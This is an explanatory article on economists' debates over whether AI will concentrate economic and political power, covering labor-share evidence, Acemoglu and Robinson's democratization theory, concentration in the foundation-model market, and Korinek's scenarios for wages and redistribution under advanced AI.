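# How Acemoglu, Korinek and other economists assess AI's concentration of economic and political power

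## Why do economists link political power to the need for workers?

Power concentration means that a few people or organizations gain a growing share of economic or political control. Economists who ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) will cause it usually start with the need for workers. For most of modern history, owners of land and factories could not get rich without employees, and governments could not raise taxes or armies without citizens. That need gave ordinary people leverage. They could strike, refuse to serve or revolt, so those at the top had to share something with them. If machines take over the work, that leverage may shrink.

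Four economists appear throughout this debate. Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Simon Johnson wrote *Power and Progress*, a history of how elites steer technology. They shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with James Robinson for work on how institutions form and shape prosperity (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*). Joseph Stiglitz of Columbia University won the 2001 prize for his work on markets in which some people know more than others. Anton Korinek, Stiglitz's co-author on AI and inequality, is a professor at the University of Virginia who moved from studying financial crises to studying AI in 2015. By September 2026 he was also heading research on transformative AI at Anthropic, according to *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026). Anthropic sells the technology whose effects Korinek forecasts, so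 it has a stake in his conclusions, but this does not refute his models, whose assumptions anyone can inspect.

### Ten tasks and the labor share

These economists track the labor share, the fraction of national income that goes to people for their work. The rest goes mainly to owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software. The labor share can fall even while wages grow. According to economists at the New York Fed, it falls when productivity, prices or both grow faster than wages. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) proves that, in a competitive economy where doubling every input doubles output, wages peak at a particular labor share. The paper estimates that the United States is still above that point, so more automation would lower the labor share and raise the average wage. It adds that inequality would rise too, because few people own much capital.

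Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a list of tasks, each done by either workers or machines. Automation in the strict sense transfers a task from workers to machines or software, which lowers the labor share. Suppose a factory spends the same amount on each of ten tasks. If workers do seven and machines do three, the labor share is 70 percent. If the factory then buys a welding robot that takes over one of the workers' tasks, the labor share falls to 60 percent.

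Suppose the robot also creates a new job, such as programming the robot and inspecting its welds. The factory now has eleven tasks, workers do seven of them, and the labor share recovers to about 64 percent. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect, and in their model new tasks always raise the labor share. With these numbers, it takes between three and four new tasks to make up for one automated task. The exact number depends on the assumption of equal spending, but in general the labor share rises or falls depending on whether new tasks outweigh automation.

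Pay is a separate matter. In *Automation*, a review of the field, Restrepo (2023) divides the impact of a new machine into two effects. The displacement effect is the loss of tasks that workers used to do. The productivity effect is the cost saving, which lets the economy produce more and so raises demand for workers in the remaining tasks. In his model, the labor share of the firm that installs the machine always falls, because displacement outweighs the productivity effect, but wages can rise or fall. The displaced group's real wages fall only if its members cannot easily move to other tasks and the machine saves little money. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines that save little "so-so" technologies, such as a self-checkout till that costs nearly as much as a cashier.

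### Has past automation lowered the labor share?

Acemoglu defended this account against Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, in the July 2026 Conversations with Tyler episode *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*. Acemoglu said that studies of firms and sectors clearly show automation cutting the labor share, but granted that the evidence for whole economies is more complicated. He also said that 40 to 50 percent of human work in the US labor market today is related to new tasks. Cowen replied that the national labor share, adjusted for pay in company stock, had fallen from 62 to 60 percent, "hardly a tragedy", and cited a new French study finding that automation does not harm the labor share.

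Considerable evidence supports Acemoglu's firm-level claim. Restrepo, his long-standing co-author and so not a neutral reviewer, collects the studies. Among French manufacturers between 2011 and 2014, firms that used robots raised their value added by 20 percent and employment by 10 percent while average wages stayed flat, so their labor share fell by 4.3 percentage points. In Spain the fall was 6.5 points. Across US industries, an increase from zero to ten robots per thousand workers was associated with a fall of 5 points. Restrepo concedes that the firm studies share a weakness, because companies that buy robots may have been growing faster than their rivals anyway.

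He also reports three studies that found no effect on firms' labor shares. They looked at tax breaks for investment in the United States, equipment subsidies in Finland, and imports of automation equipment in France. Restrepo argues that these firms were buying machines for new products, or more of the machines they already had, and that neither takes tasks away from workers. This is convincing for Finland, where the subsidy did pay for machinery to make new products. It is less convincing for the French imports, which were labeled as automation equipment. Pushed much further, the argument would make the theory true by definition, since any machine that did not change the labor share would not count as automation. In the Cato Institute's *What Are the Labor and Product Market Effects of Automation?*, Philippe Aghion and his co-authors on the French imports conclude instead that automation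 can raise demand for labor, and that workers, consumers and owners can all share in the gains.

Barany, Patel and Siegel (2026) followed French firms from 1994 to 2019 in *Does Automation Lower the Labor Share?*, the study Cowen had in mind. They reasoned that when a firm automates, its routine jobs and labor share should fall together. Instead, the two changes were either unrelated, or the labor share tended to rise as routine jobs disappeared. They conclude that automation is not driving the labor share in France. This is a serious result, but it uses the loss of routine jobs as a stand-in for automation. Firms also shed routine jobs by outsourcing them or moving them abroad, which could make this measure less accurate. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, LeLarge and Restrepo, 2020) studied robot adoption directly and found significant falls in the labor share among French adopters.

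Both French studies could be right if robots matter a lot to the few firms that have them and little to everyone else. Acemoglu and his co-authors disagree. They argue that firms with robots are larger and grow faster than their competitors, so the effect on the overall labor share exceeds the effect inside each firm. The two studies disagree about this overall effect, and nobody has resolved the question.

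Acemoglu said the best data on new tasks came from his MIT colleague David Autor, but Autor's published figure is higher than the one Acemoglu gave. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) estimate that roughly 60 percent of US employment in 2018 was in job titles that the Census Bureau had added to its index since 1940. The additions include "Artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "Sommelier" in 2010. The Bureau does not count how many people hold each title, so Autor and colleagues imputed the number. If a third of the titles within an occupation are new, they assign a third of its workers to new work. They call the result approximate. When they checked the method against complete records for 1940, employment in new titles rose less than one for one with their share of titles, so Acemoglu's lower number is not unreasonable.

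Autor and colleagues also studied the race between automation and new tasks, using the text of patents to separate inventions that replace what workers do from inventions that improve what workers produce. Inventions that improved workers' output led to new job titles and more employment, while those that replaced their work reduced employment. The reductions have grown over the past four decades and the gains have not, though the researchers warn that their measures are too rough for a firm conclusion. Before 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and clerical jobs. Since then, it has appeared mostly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services.

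Cowen's "62 to 60" is harder to check because he named neither a source nor a period. Official figures show a much larger fall. According to the New York Fed, the labor share stayed around 63 percent through the late twentieth century. Fortune (2026) reported that it was 53.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics began its records in 1947. The Bureau's index, available in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), fell another 1.6 percent over the following year.

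These figures may exaggerate the fall in labor's share of income, because they include money that replaces worn-out equipment or goes to taxes, which nobody takes home. The Tax Foundation, a think tank, removes both and finds that employees received about 69 percent of what was left in the late 1940s, about 75 percent in the 1970s and 68.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026. On this measure, the labor share is roughly where it stood in the late 1940s, but it is still almost seven points below its 1970s level, a larger drop than Cowen allowed.

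The national labor share has fallen by more than he suggested, but that doesn't show that automation is the cause. Restrepo calls the economy-wide effect "harder to sign", because automation also raises wages in general and shifts business between firms. He notes that the labor share of the typical US firm has not fallen since the 1980s, even though the national share has. The decline isn't evidence of AI's effects either. The New York Fed economists found that the drop since the pandemic resembles earlier ones in its timing over the business cycle and in the role of shifts between parts of the economy. Korinek, who expects AI to transform everything, told Cole that in the big macroeconomic picture "you can't really see AI anywhere yet".

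### From the workplace to the vote

Economists link political power to the need for workers through a theory of democratization that Acemoglu and Robinson set out in the article *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) and the book *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). They ask why a rich elite that holds all formal power would give the vote to a poor majority that will use it to tax the rich.

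In their model, the majority cannot vote, but it is large enough to threaten revolution when it can organize, as it occasionally does in a slump or after a lost war. The elite can respond by sending in troops, handing out money or extending the vote. Troops are costly and may fail. Money is cheaper, but once the threat fades, the elite has no reason to keep paying. Everyone can foresee this, so nobody believes the elite's promise of future payments. Extending the vote works because it leaves the majority in charge of taxes after the crisis has passed.

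In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a majority that can rarely threaten revolution wins democracy, while one that can threaten it often may not. Suppose a revolution would be worth 3 a year to the majority, and the elite, which pays only when threatened, can hand over at most 10 in any one year. If the majority can mount a threat only one year in ten, it can expect an average of 1 a year after the present crisis. Over a long period revolution is worth more, so the elite must offer something lasting, such as a vote that yields 4 every year. But if the majority can mount a threat every second year, it can expect an average of 5 a year without the vote, and the elite can keep its monopoly on power by paying each time. Acemoglu and Robinson used this result to explain why imperial Germany, with its well-organized socialist movement, got social insurance before full democracy.

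The historical evidence is decent but contested. In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that riots by English farm laborers in 1830 and 1831 increased support for parliamentary reform in nearby constituencies. In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue instead that much of the British elite wanted a wider vote because it pushed politicians to provide public goods such as sanitation rather than hand out favors. If they are right, the majority's power to threaten mattered less than Acemoglu and Robinson think.

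Factory owners who need workers lose production for as long as they are in conflict with them, which is also why strikes work. In their 2006 book, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that industrialists therefore have more to lose from repression than landowners do. If a factory ran without people, nobody could halt its production by withholding their work. This extension is an inference from the model, and it is incomplete because people without jobs can still riot, and may have more reason to.

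Acemoglu's 2026 book, *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*, adds consent as a second link. Liberal democracy, he argues, rested on a promise of shared prosperity as well as on elections and rights. Automation is central to his account because, in his words, it "severs the link between mass production and shared prosperity". As the economy moved away from industry, an educated elite grew larger and more powerful, the center-left became the party of that elite, and much of the working class abandoned it. Acemoglu counts as working class anyone who lives mainly from a job rather than from capital or family money, which is most people. In Jacobin's *The Call for Working-Class Liberalism Is Coming From Inside the House* (2026), Gerard Di Trolio objects from the left that the book needs a fuller account of class, war and worker organization. He also considers China the greatest challenge to Acemoglu's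 wider theory of institutions, because it is now advancing the technological frontier in several industries under authoritarian rule.

Acemoglu applied this argument to AI when he spoke to Lichtenberg about the book in August 2026. If 50, 60 or 70 percent of people become jobless and feel dispensable, he said, "I don't think we can have a liberal democracy". No democracy has ever been in that situation, and he offered no model to support his judgment. His view also differs from the older theory, in which democracy depends on people's power to make an elite listen. If democracy depends instead on people sharing in prosperity, a government could in principle replace lost wages with generous payments. Under the older theory, those payments would last only as long as somebody could enforce them.

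## How can a small elite turn new technology into wealth and political power?

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Johnson argue that elites have often kept the gains from new technology for themselves, and that everyone else benefited only once they had enough power to demand a share. They dispute what they call the productivity bandwagon, which Johnson defines in *Why the Power of Technology Rarely Goes to the People* (MIT Sloan Management Review) as the belief that wages, opportunities and health improve when technology does.

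Acemoglu and Johnson think workers benefit from new technology only if it makes employers want more workers and workers have enough bargaining power to claim part of the gain. Suppose a mill employs 100 weavers to make 1,000 yards of cloth a day, and new looms let 20 weavers make the same amount. Each weaver can now make five times as much, so the mill will keep all 100 only if it can sell 5,000 yards a day. If it can't, and no new kinds of work appear, the looms reduce the demand for workers. Bargaining power matters because even an employer who wants more workers has little reason to raise pay if workers cannot leave, organize or vote.

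### Cathedrals and cotton mills

Medieval watermills and windmills raised farm output, but peasants lacked bargaining power, and lords forced them to work the land without having to pay them more. According to Next Big Idea Club's summary of the book *Power and Progress*, those in power spent the proceeds on cathedrals while peasants' living standards stayed abysmal.

Coercion only partly explains why larger harvests didn't improve diets more in medieval England. The population more than doubled between 1086 and 1300, and much of the extra food went to feeding the additional people. When the Black Death then killed at least a third of the population, wages rose despite the Crown's attempts to cap them, because workers were scarce and had more bargaining power.

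Acemoglu and Johnson argue that the main problem in early industrial Britain was weak demand for workers. Textile machines replaced skilled hand workers faster than new work appeared, and MIT's summary of their book describes a hundred years of stagnant incomes for working people. David Ricardo, the leading economist of the time, revised his view of how machinery affects demand for labor. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) think that what he learned about power looms while serving on a parliamentary committee on poor relief probably influenced him.

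They date widely shared prosperity from about 1850. By then, they argue, steamships and telegraphs were creating new jobs, and workers were gaining countervailing power (the ability of workers, voters, courts or rival groups to check an elite). The economist Paul Seabright, reviewing the book for the TLS (2024), accepts this part of the argument. Factories made conditions worse at first, but also brought workers together in workplaces and city streets, where they could organize.

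In Noahpinion's *Book review*, the economics blogger Noah Smith disputes Acemoglu and Johnson's history of early industrialization. He cites estimates by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts that British real wages rose about 12 percent between 1770 and 1820, while output per worker rose about 16 percent. These figures suggest that wages grew slowly mainly because productivity did. Profits rose from 17.2 percent of GDP in 1770 to 31.3 percent in 1860, but mostly at the expense of landowners, and labor's share barely changed. The numbers are contested, since Crafts was correcting earlier claims of a much wider gap between wage and productivity growth. If he is right, Britain's factory owners grew rich by displacing an older elite, and the period supports Acemoglu and Johnson's argument less than they need.

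Smith also points out that Chinese garment workers used descendants of the same machines while their wages soared. This is consistent with Acemoglu's task framework, in which wages can rise when people gain new work, as those leaving farms did in Chinese factories. The power loom instead took work from English hand weavers. The comparison still counts against blaming the inventors, since similar machines had opposite effects in the two countries. Smith's most serious criticism is that the book contains no example of a union or government pushing a company to develop a different technology for workers' benefit.

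### How persuasion becomes power

Acemoglu and Johnson think technology companies in a democracy rely mainly on persuasion, because they can't use force as a medieval lord could. They call today's tech leaders a "vision oligarchy", a small circle with a shared idea of what technology is for. A hostile review in Reason (2023) quotes passages in which they write that this circle sees no "need to consult the rest of the population" and has won over journalists, politicians and academics.

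In *Dr. Pangloss's Panopticon* (2024), the political scientist Henry Farrell quotes the book at length to explain how a small elite turns new technology into wealth and power. Rich people can pay for lobbying and media attention. They have friends and former colleagues in government, as Wall Street did, and people tend to imitate anyone who looks successful. A group that profits from one technology therefore gains money and status, which help it persuade others to adopt the technology it prefers next.

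Smith objects that winning an argument in a free society does not belong in the same category as slavery or feudalism. Acemoglu and Johnson define power as the ability to achieve one's objectives. Smith complains that this definition explains nothing, because it counts anyone who gets what they want as having been powerful. He also reads them as attributing the tech leaders' success to luck.

Farrell replies that they say nearly the opposite. Chance plays some part, but the rich and well connected are systematically more likely to be heard. He cites a study by Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu of American judges who attended free-market economics seminars paid for by right-wing foundations. The seminars had measurable long-term effects on the judges' decisions and on those of colleagues who worked with them.

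That is good evidence that money can buy influence without force, although it concerns judges rather than voters or technology. Smith is still right that persuasion differs from slavery in an important way, because people can change their minds. He says they already have, and points to the warnings about AI that now fill the internet. Farrell leaves the dispute over history to Acemoglu and Johnson, but he concedes that Smith is right about Henry Ford. The book praises Ford for cooperating with his workers, but he hired thugs to attack union organizers.

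Seabright makes a different criticism, that a technology can shift power regardless of what anyone decides about it. Spears and bows made prehistoric communities more equal because they gave the weak a better chance against the strong than clubs had. Whether AI has the opposite effect depends partly on how many organizations can afford to build it.

### Is the AI industry concentrating?

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, find strong pressure toward concentration in the market for foundation models, large AI models that developers train once and then adapt to many uses. Training is expensive but answering each question costs little, so the company with the most customers has the lowest cost per customer. The same model can also check code, plan holidays and give health advice, which spreads the training cost across many industries.

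New companies need computing power, data and skilled staff, and all three are hard to get. When Korinek and Vipra wrote, the computing power used to train leading models had been growing about fourfold a year for 15 years, and spending on it about threefold. Nvidia supplied an estimated 98 percent of the graphics chips in data centers. Many news sites had begun blocking the software that collects training text. This favors companies such as Google and Meta that own large stores of data. Researchers prefer to work where there is the most computing power, so newcomers have to pay extra to hire them.

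A large market share does not prove market power. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that companies can also win a large share by being more efficient. But if training costs keep rising, the market could end up dominated by the one or few companies that survive. Suppose each developer must spend $1 billion a year on training, and customers pay a total of $10 billion a year above running costs. The market can support at most ten developers. If training costs rise to $10 billion each and total revenue above running costs rises to only $40 billion, it can support at most four. Korinek and Vipra do not know whether costs or revenue will grow faster.

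Users' habits and the data they generate also protect the leader. Network effects are weaker than on social media, because one person gains little from others using the same chatbot. But Korinek and Vipra identify an advantage that social media companies never had: the lab with the best model can use it to build the next one faster, and so may pull further ahead. They warn that if such a lab built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive work a human can, market concentration would probably give it unprecedented power far beyond the economy.

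The AI market that Korinek and Vipra observed was fiercely competitive. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. By November 2024, 16 labs had surpassed the original GPT-4, and Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Many observers thought prices barely covered running costs. Korinek and Vipra are not fully reassured, because digital platforms also went through years of loss-making competition before a few winners emerged. They suggest requiring companies to share some data and research, making it easier for customers to switch, and watching deals between AI labs and the large companies that supply their computing power. They concede that publishing powerful models for anyone to use, which helps competition, may become too dangerous.

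Cowen thinks open models, which anyone can download and run, have largely settled the matter. In the July 2026 Conversations with Tyler episode, he told Acemoglu that many large American companies already use open models, often Chinese ones, and that by some accounts these models are only nine months behind the best closed ones. He argued that in such a competitive market the gains will go to users, as they did with electricity and antibiotics.

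Cowen admitted that the nine-month figure was debatable. Data Korinek and Vipra collected in November 2024 also suggest a modest gap. Scores on a leaderboard that ranks models by which answers users prefer imply that OpenAI's best model would beat Meta's open Llama 3.1 about 60 percent of the time. The leaderboard covers only publicly available models, so the gap between open models and those the leading labs use internally could be larger.

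Acemoglu told Cowen that he goes "back and forth" on the question. He put the chance that the makers of foundation models will not capture the gains at about 30 percent, a figure he said he was "just making up". In that case, rivals could easily copy their models, and the profits would go to chipmakers such as Nvidia or to companies that build applications. When Cowen asked why the figure wasn't 95 percent, Acemoglu pointed to the high valuations of AI companies and the US-China rivalry. He thought both showed that people expect the winner to take most of the market.

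That is weak evidence, because investors can be wrong, and Korinek and Vipra note that many companies enter such markets hoping to be the one that wins. But Acemoglu's 30 percent scenario isn't the one Cowen describes either. If Nvidia collected the profits, wealth would still be concentrated, but in a different company.

### Would competition be enough?

Acemoglu has long doubted that competition could solve the problem. In *Harms of AI* (2021), he wrote that promoting competition alone "may be insufficient", because the harm comes from developing and using AI to strengthen companies and governments against workers and citizens. On this view, ten rival companies selling software that replaces clerks could do as much harm as one, perhaps more, since competition would make the software cheaper. He acknowledged having no conclusive evidence that the harms were imminent or substantial. In slides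 for a talk that October, Acemoglu (2021) listed the "futility of relying on competition" among his main points.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, give another reason why competition may not be enough. They start from Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that central planning fails because useful knowledge is scattered among people who cannot pass all of it on. They say AI weakens this argument because it can record and transfer knowledge that used to exist only in a local worker's head, and because it lets a central office process far more information.

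They model a company, such as a café chain, with a headquarters and two local managers. A manager who owns her café works harder, because she could keep some of the benefit even if she fell out with headquarters. If headquarters owns the cafés, it can coordinate them. The chain does better if the manager owns her café, as long as only she knows the neighborhood's tastes and cannot pass that knowledge on.

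Once AI makes the knowledge transferable, whether central ownership produces more depends on two numbers. The first, λ, is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort. The second, α, is the fraction of that effort's value, before any gain from coordination, that she could realize without headquarters. Central ownership is certain to produce more if λ is greater than 1 + 3α. If she could realize a tenth of the value alone, a coordination gain of more than 30 percent is enough to guarantee this. If she could realize half, the guarantee requires a gain of more than 150 percent.

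Whether central ownership is better also depends on how many businesses headquarters can keep track of. Suppose a chain has 100 similar cafés, and each manager could realize a tenth of the value alone. If headquarters can keep track of only 20 cafés, central ownership is sure to be better in the model only if coordination makes effort about 5.5 times as valuable. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, a gain of just over 10 percent is enough.

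Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence mostly comes from older information technology. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell store managers when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart used a satellite network to move decisions about inventory from its stores to its headquarters. The four largest US retailers' share of sales rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig caution that these trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI. They also expect some decisions to stay local, because AI may handle rare situations badly, signals take time to travel, and laws may require a human to decide.

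Cheap open models would not prevent this kind of centralization. A retail chain could download one and use it to take decisions away from its store managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that large companies can turn economic power into political power by lobbying, and that those whose AI systems filter the news can also influence public debate. They think the danger depends mostly on whether anyone can hold the companies to account.

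### Who would redirect AI?

Acemoglu's main remedy is pro-worker AI, which helps workers do new or more skilled tasks instead of replacing them. He told Cowen that it could give nurses, electricians and journalists the information and training to do things they couldn't do before. As evidence that companies have a choice, he said that Japanese, South Korean and to some extent German carmakers redesigned jobs around their robots and created many new tasks, while American carmakers did not. In response to the book's version of this example, Smith notes that Japanese manufacturing wages have fallen since the early 1990s. Those wages depend on much more than robots, so the decline doesn't show that redesigning jobs failed, but the benefit to workers remains unproven.

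Acemoglu wants to start by changing the public narrative and the aspirations of tech entrepreneurs, with government in a supporting role, rather than have a regulator decide which AI counts as pro-worker. In *Power and Progress*, he and Johnson also propose subsidies for technologies that raise the labor share, as well as stronger unions and labor laws. Smith replies that nobody can tell in advance which technologies those are. He points out that experts expected AI to replace radiologists, but demand for radiologists boomed. He would rather subsidize wages directly and let companies work out which technologies make workers worth hiring. This avoids having to predict which technologies will help workers, but it leaves the choice of technology to the people whose influence worries Acemoglu.

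Acemoglu and Johnson want more people to have a say in that choice. In passages that Farrell quotes, they argue that democracy works well partly because "cacophonous voices" make it hard for one group to impose a selfish or overconfident vision. Cowen told Acemoglu that he would instead leave most policy to the educated elite, who he thinks usually know best, and make everyone else feel included enough not to bring the system down. Acemoglu rejected this, saying that people cannot be truly free under a clear hierarchy, whether it rests on education, race or income. He still wants governments to use experts, but said it is an unsolved challenge to do so without creating an insular and overconfident technocracy.

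This part of the argument is the least developed, and even Farrell, who admires the book, finds its last chapter unsatisfying. Acemoglu asks tech entrepreneurs to change their aspirations, but by his own account they profit from their current ones. Elected governments could act instead, though he and Johnson believe these entrepreneurs' companies have great influence over politicians. Unions could press employers to use AI differently, much as they demanded training for new machinery in the 1960s, but their leverage depends on employers still needing their members.

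## What happens to incomes and political power if AI can do most work?

Acemoglu has long expected AI to take over workers' tasks slowly, which would delay the point at which employers might stop needing workers. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital, by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his corresponding estimate that AI would raise US GDP by 1.1 to 1.6 percent over the decade.

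Acemoglu multiplied the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* traces that share to two studies. One found that AI could help with about 20 percent of tasks, and the other found that using it would pay off in 23 percent of such cases. Together they give 4.6 percent of all tasks, and an average saving of about 14 percent on those tasks produces Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66 percent. If AI affected 20 percent of tasks and saved 30 percent on each, the same formula would give 6 percent.

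The essay objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important channels. The objection is fair, since savings on existing tasks don't include new products or faster scientific research. The two studies behind his inputs are also dated. They are from 2023 and 2024, and the second looked at computer vision rather than language models.

In the July 2026 Conversations with Tyler episode, Acemoglu said he would now raise his estimate "a little bit, but not radically". Models had advanced faster than he expected, but the applications that ordinary companies need had developed "pretty sluggishly". He said AI agents might change this within two or three years. The host, Tyler Cowen, thought AI would add at least half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, or more than seven times Acemoglu's 2024 ceiling over ten years. Acemoglu said that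 would be amazing, but he expected one or two very fast years in an otherwise unremarkable decade.

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) note that AI use has grown rapidly but has so far had little effect on the labor market as a whole. They say this could mean that AI's effects will stay small, or that much larger ones are only beginning.

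AI may already be leading companies to hire fewer young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement* (2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, with no discernible fall in total headcount. But a Statistics Canada study, reported by Head Topics in November 2026, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so a general slowdown in hiring could explain part of the pattern.

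Korinek expects faster change than Acemoglu does. In an interview with the Richmond Fed's magazine (Sablik, 2025, *Anton Korinek*), he guessed that the leading AI labs are "not too wrong" about their timelines. He told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two will show how rapidly AI's capabilities and use are growing.

### When workers stop being scarce

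In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) uses three formulas to explain what is at stake. In each, Y is output, A is the level of technology, and F is the rule for turning inputs into output.

He models the economy before the Industrial Revolution as Y = AF(T, L), where T is land and L is labor. Land was fixed, so as the population grew, each person had less of it to work, until one more worker produced only enough to survive. Land was therefore valuable, and an additional worker was economically dispensable.

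Output in the industrial economy can be written as Y = AF(K, L), where A is technology, K is capital and L is labor. Companies could keep building machines, but the number of workers grew slowly, so labor became the scarce input. Each worker had more and better equipment, and employers had to compete for people to operate it. Output in advanced countries has grown about twentyfold since industrialization began, and wages have risen with it.

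With AGI, the formula becomes Y = AF(K, L + M), where M stands for robots and computers running AI. The formula adds M to L because Korinek assumes these machines can do anything a worker can. An employer then has no reason to pay a person more than the equivalent machine costs, and companies can keep making more machines.

Suppose 60 percent of national income pays for work, whether people or machines do it. People receive all of that if they do all the work, but only 6 percent of national income if machines do nine-tenths of it. Their total income would then be the same as before if the economy had grown tenfold in the meantime, but 60 percent lower if it had grown only fourfold.

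Korinek lists several reasons people might stay in demand. The law requires judges and company officers to be human, patients may want a human therapist, and soccer fans may not care for a team of robots. He expects the legal barriers to weaken over time and the preference for human company to last longer. Others argue that comparative advantage will always give people work, since even someone who is worse at everything can gain by specializing and trading. Korinek answers that horses still have a comparative advantage over engines, yet engines destroyed most of their economic value. He is right that the principle guarantees gains from trade but not a living wage.

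Korinek and Donghyun Suh, an economist at the Bank of Korea, simulated the transition in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They rank tasks by how much computation each requires and assume that AI can do harder ones every year. If there are always harder tasks left for people, output grows at about 2 percent a year and wages rise roughly in line with the returns to capital. If there is a hardest task and AI reaches it in 20 years, wages grow slightly at first and then collapse, while economic growth eventually settles at 18 percent a year. If AI reaches it in five years, wages collapse after about three.

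In both AGI scenarios, wages collapse before machines can do everything. As fewer tasks are left for humans, there are too many workers for them, and some have to compete directly with machines. In a fourth scenario, a burst of automation causes a similar collapse, but only people can do a long tail of remaining tasks. Wages recover once companies have built enough capital to make human labor scarce again.

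The results of these simulations depend on the parameters Korinek and Suh chose. The 20-year and 5-year timelines match the range the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023 for the arrival of AGI. The simulations show what could happen if AGI arrived on such a timetable, but they are not evidence that it will.

### Could the winners compensate the losers?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2019), Korinek and Stiglitz describe two ways some people gain when technology replaces workers. Innovators profit from their inventions. The technology also changes wages and prices, which moves income from the workers it replaces to the owners of whatever the new machines need, such as land or capital. Under plausible conditions, a government can tax these owners' windfall to compensate workers without discouraging innovation.

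Suppose a machine raises an economy's output from $100 to $110 but cuts workers' income from $60 to $50. The owners gain $20, so they could pay the workers $10 to cover their loss and still be $10 better off than before. But taxing the owners to fund that payment can discourage investment. If getting $10 to the workers cost the owners $22, the owners would end up $2 worse off than before.

Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* cites a study in which IMF researchers modelled a 15 percent tax on capital income in the UK. In their model, households lost more than twice as much income as the tax raised. A tax on windfalls alone should do less damage, but governments have trouble telling a windfall from an ordinary return on investment.

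When compensation is this costly, it may be better to influence which technologies companies develop. In *Steering Technological Progress* (2025), Korinek and Stiglitz find that doing so brings greater benefits where social safety nets work badly. These benefits grow at first as technology makes labor less valuable, but they shrink once human work is worth so little that creating demand for it achieves little. Redistribution then becomes the better policy. On this analysis, Acemoglu's pro-worker AI is suited to an economy where labor is still valuable, and it would help least if labor became almost worthless, which is the future Korinek worries about most.

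Poor countries may have nobody to compensate them for their losses from AI. Korinek writes that he and Stiglitz expect AI to hurt many of these countries especially badly, because they compete by offering cheap labor. A national government can tax the people in its country who gain from AI, but no global institution can redistribute on a large scale between countries.

### A smaller share of a larger economy

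Korinek and colleagues estimate how income would be split between workers and owners in three scenarios for the United States, but they don't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labor income, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
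| Total capital income, compared with no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Unemployment rate (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and creates no new tasks for people. Suppose GDP without AI would have been $100, with $60 going to workers and $40 to owners of capital. With AI, GDP is $132.40. Workers still get about $60, or 45.2 percent of the total, while owners get about $73.

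Within the total for workers, a large amount of income shifts from cognitive occupations to others. Wages in cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office jobs, are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, and there are a fifth fewer of these jobs than in 2026. Wages in all other occupations, such as construction, are about a third higher because those workers are comparatively scarce. Restoring the lost income of cognitive workers would take a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined. Korinek and colleagues know of no precedent for transfers that large in response to technological change.

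The economist Alex Tabarrok finds the same numbers reassuring. In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026), he argues that AI will require less redistribution than people fear, because a smaller share of a much larger economy can be worth just as much. When he extended the scenarios to ten years, workers as a group needed a transfer only in the modest scenario. He also expects much of the adjustment to happen without layoffs, as accountants retire and young people train as nurses instead.

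Governments could also help workers by moving taxes from labor to consumption. Tabarrok assumes that workers' share of consumption equals their share of income. If that share is 45 percent, workers would save a dollar for every dollar of labor tax removed and pay 45 cents more in consumption tax. Moving taxes worth 5 percent of GDP would leave them better off by 2.75 percent of GDP. The change would do little for people who have lost their jobs, and Tabarrok accepts that they would still need payments.

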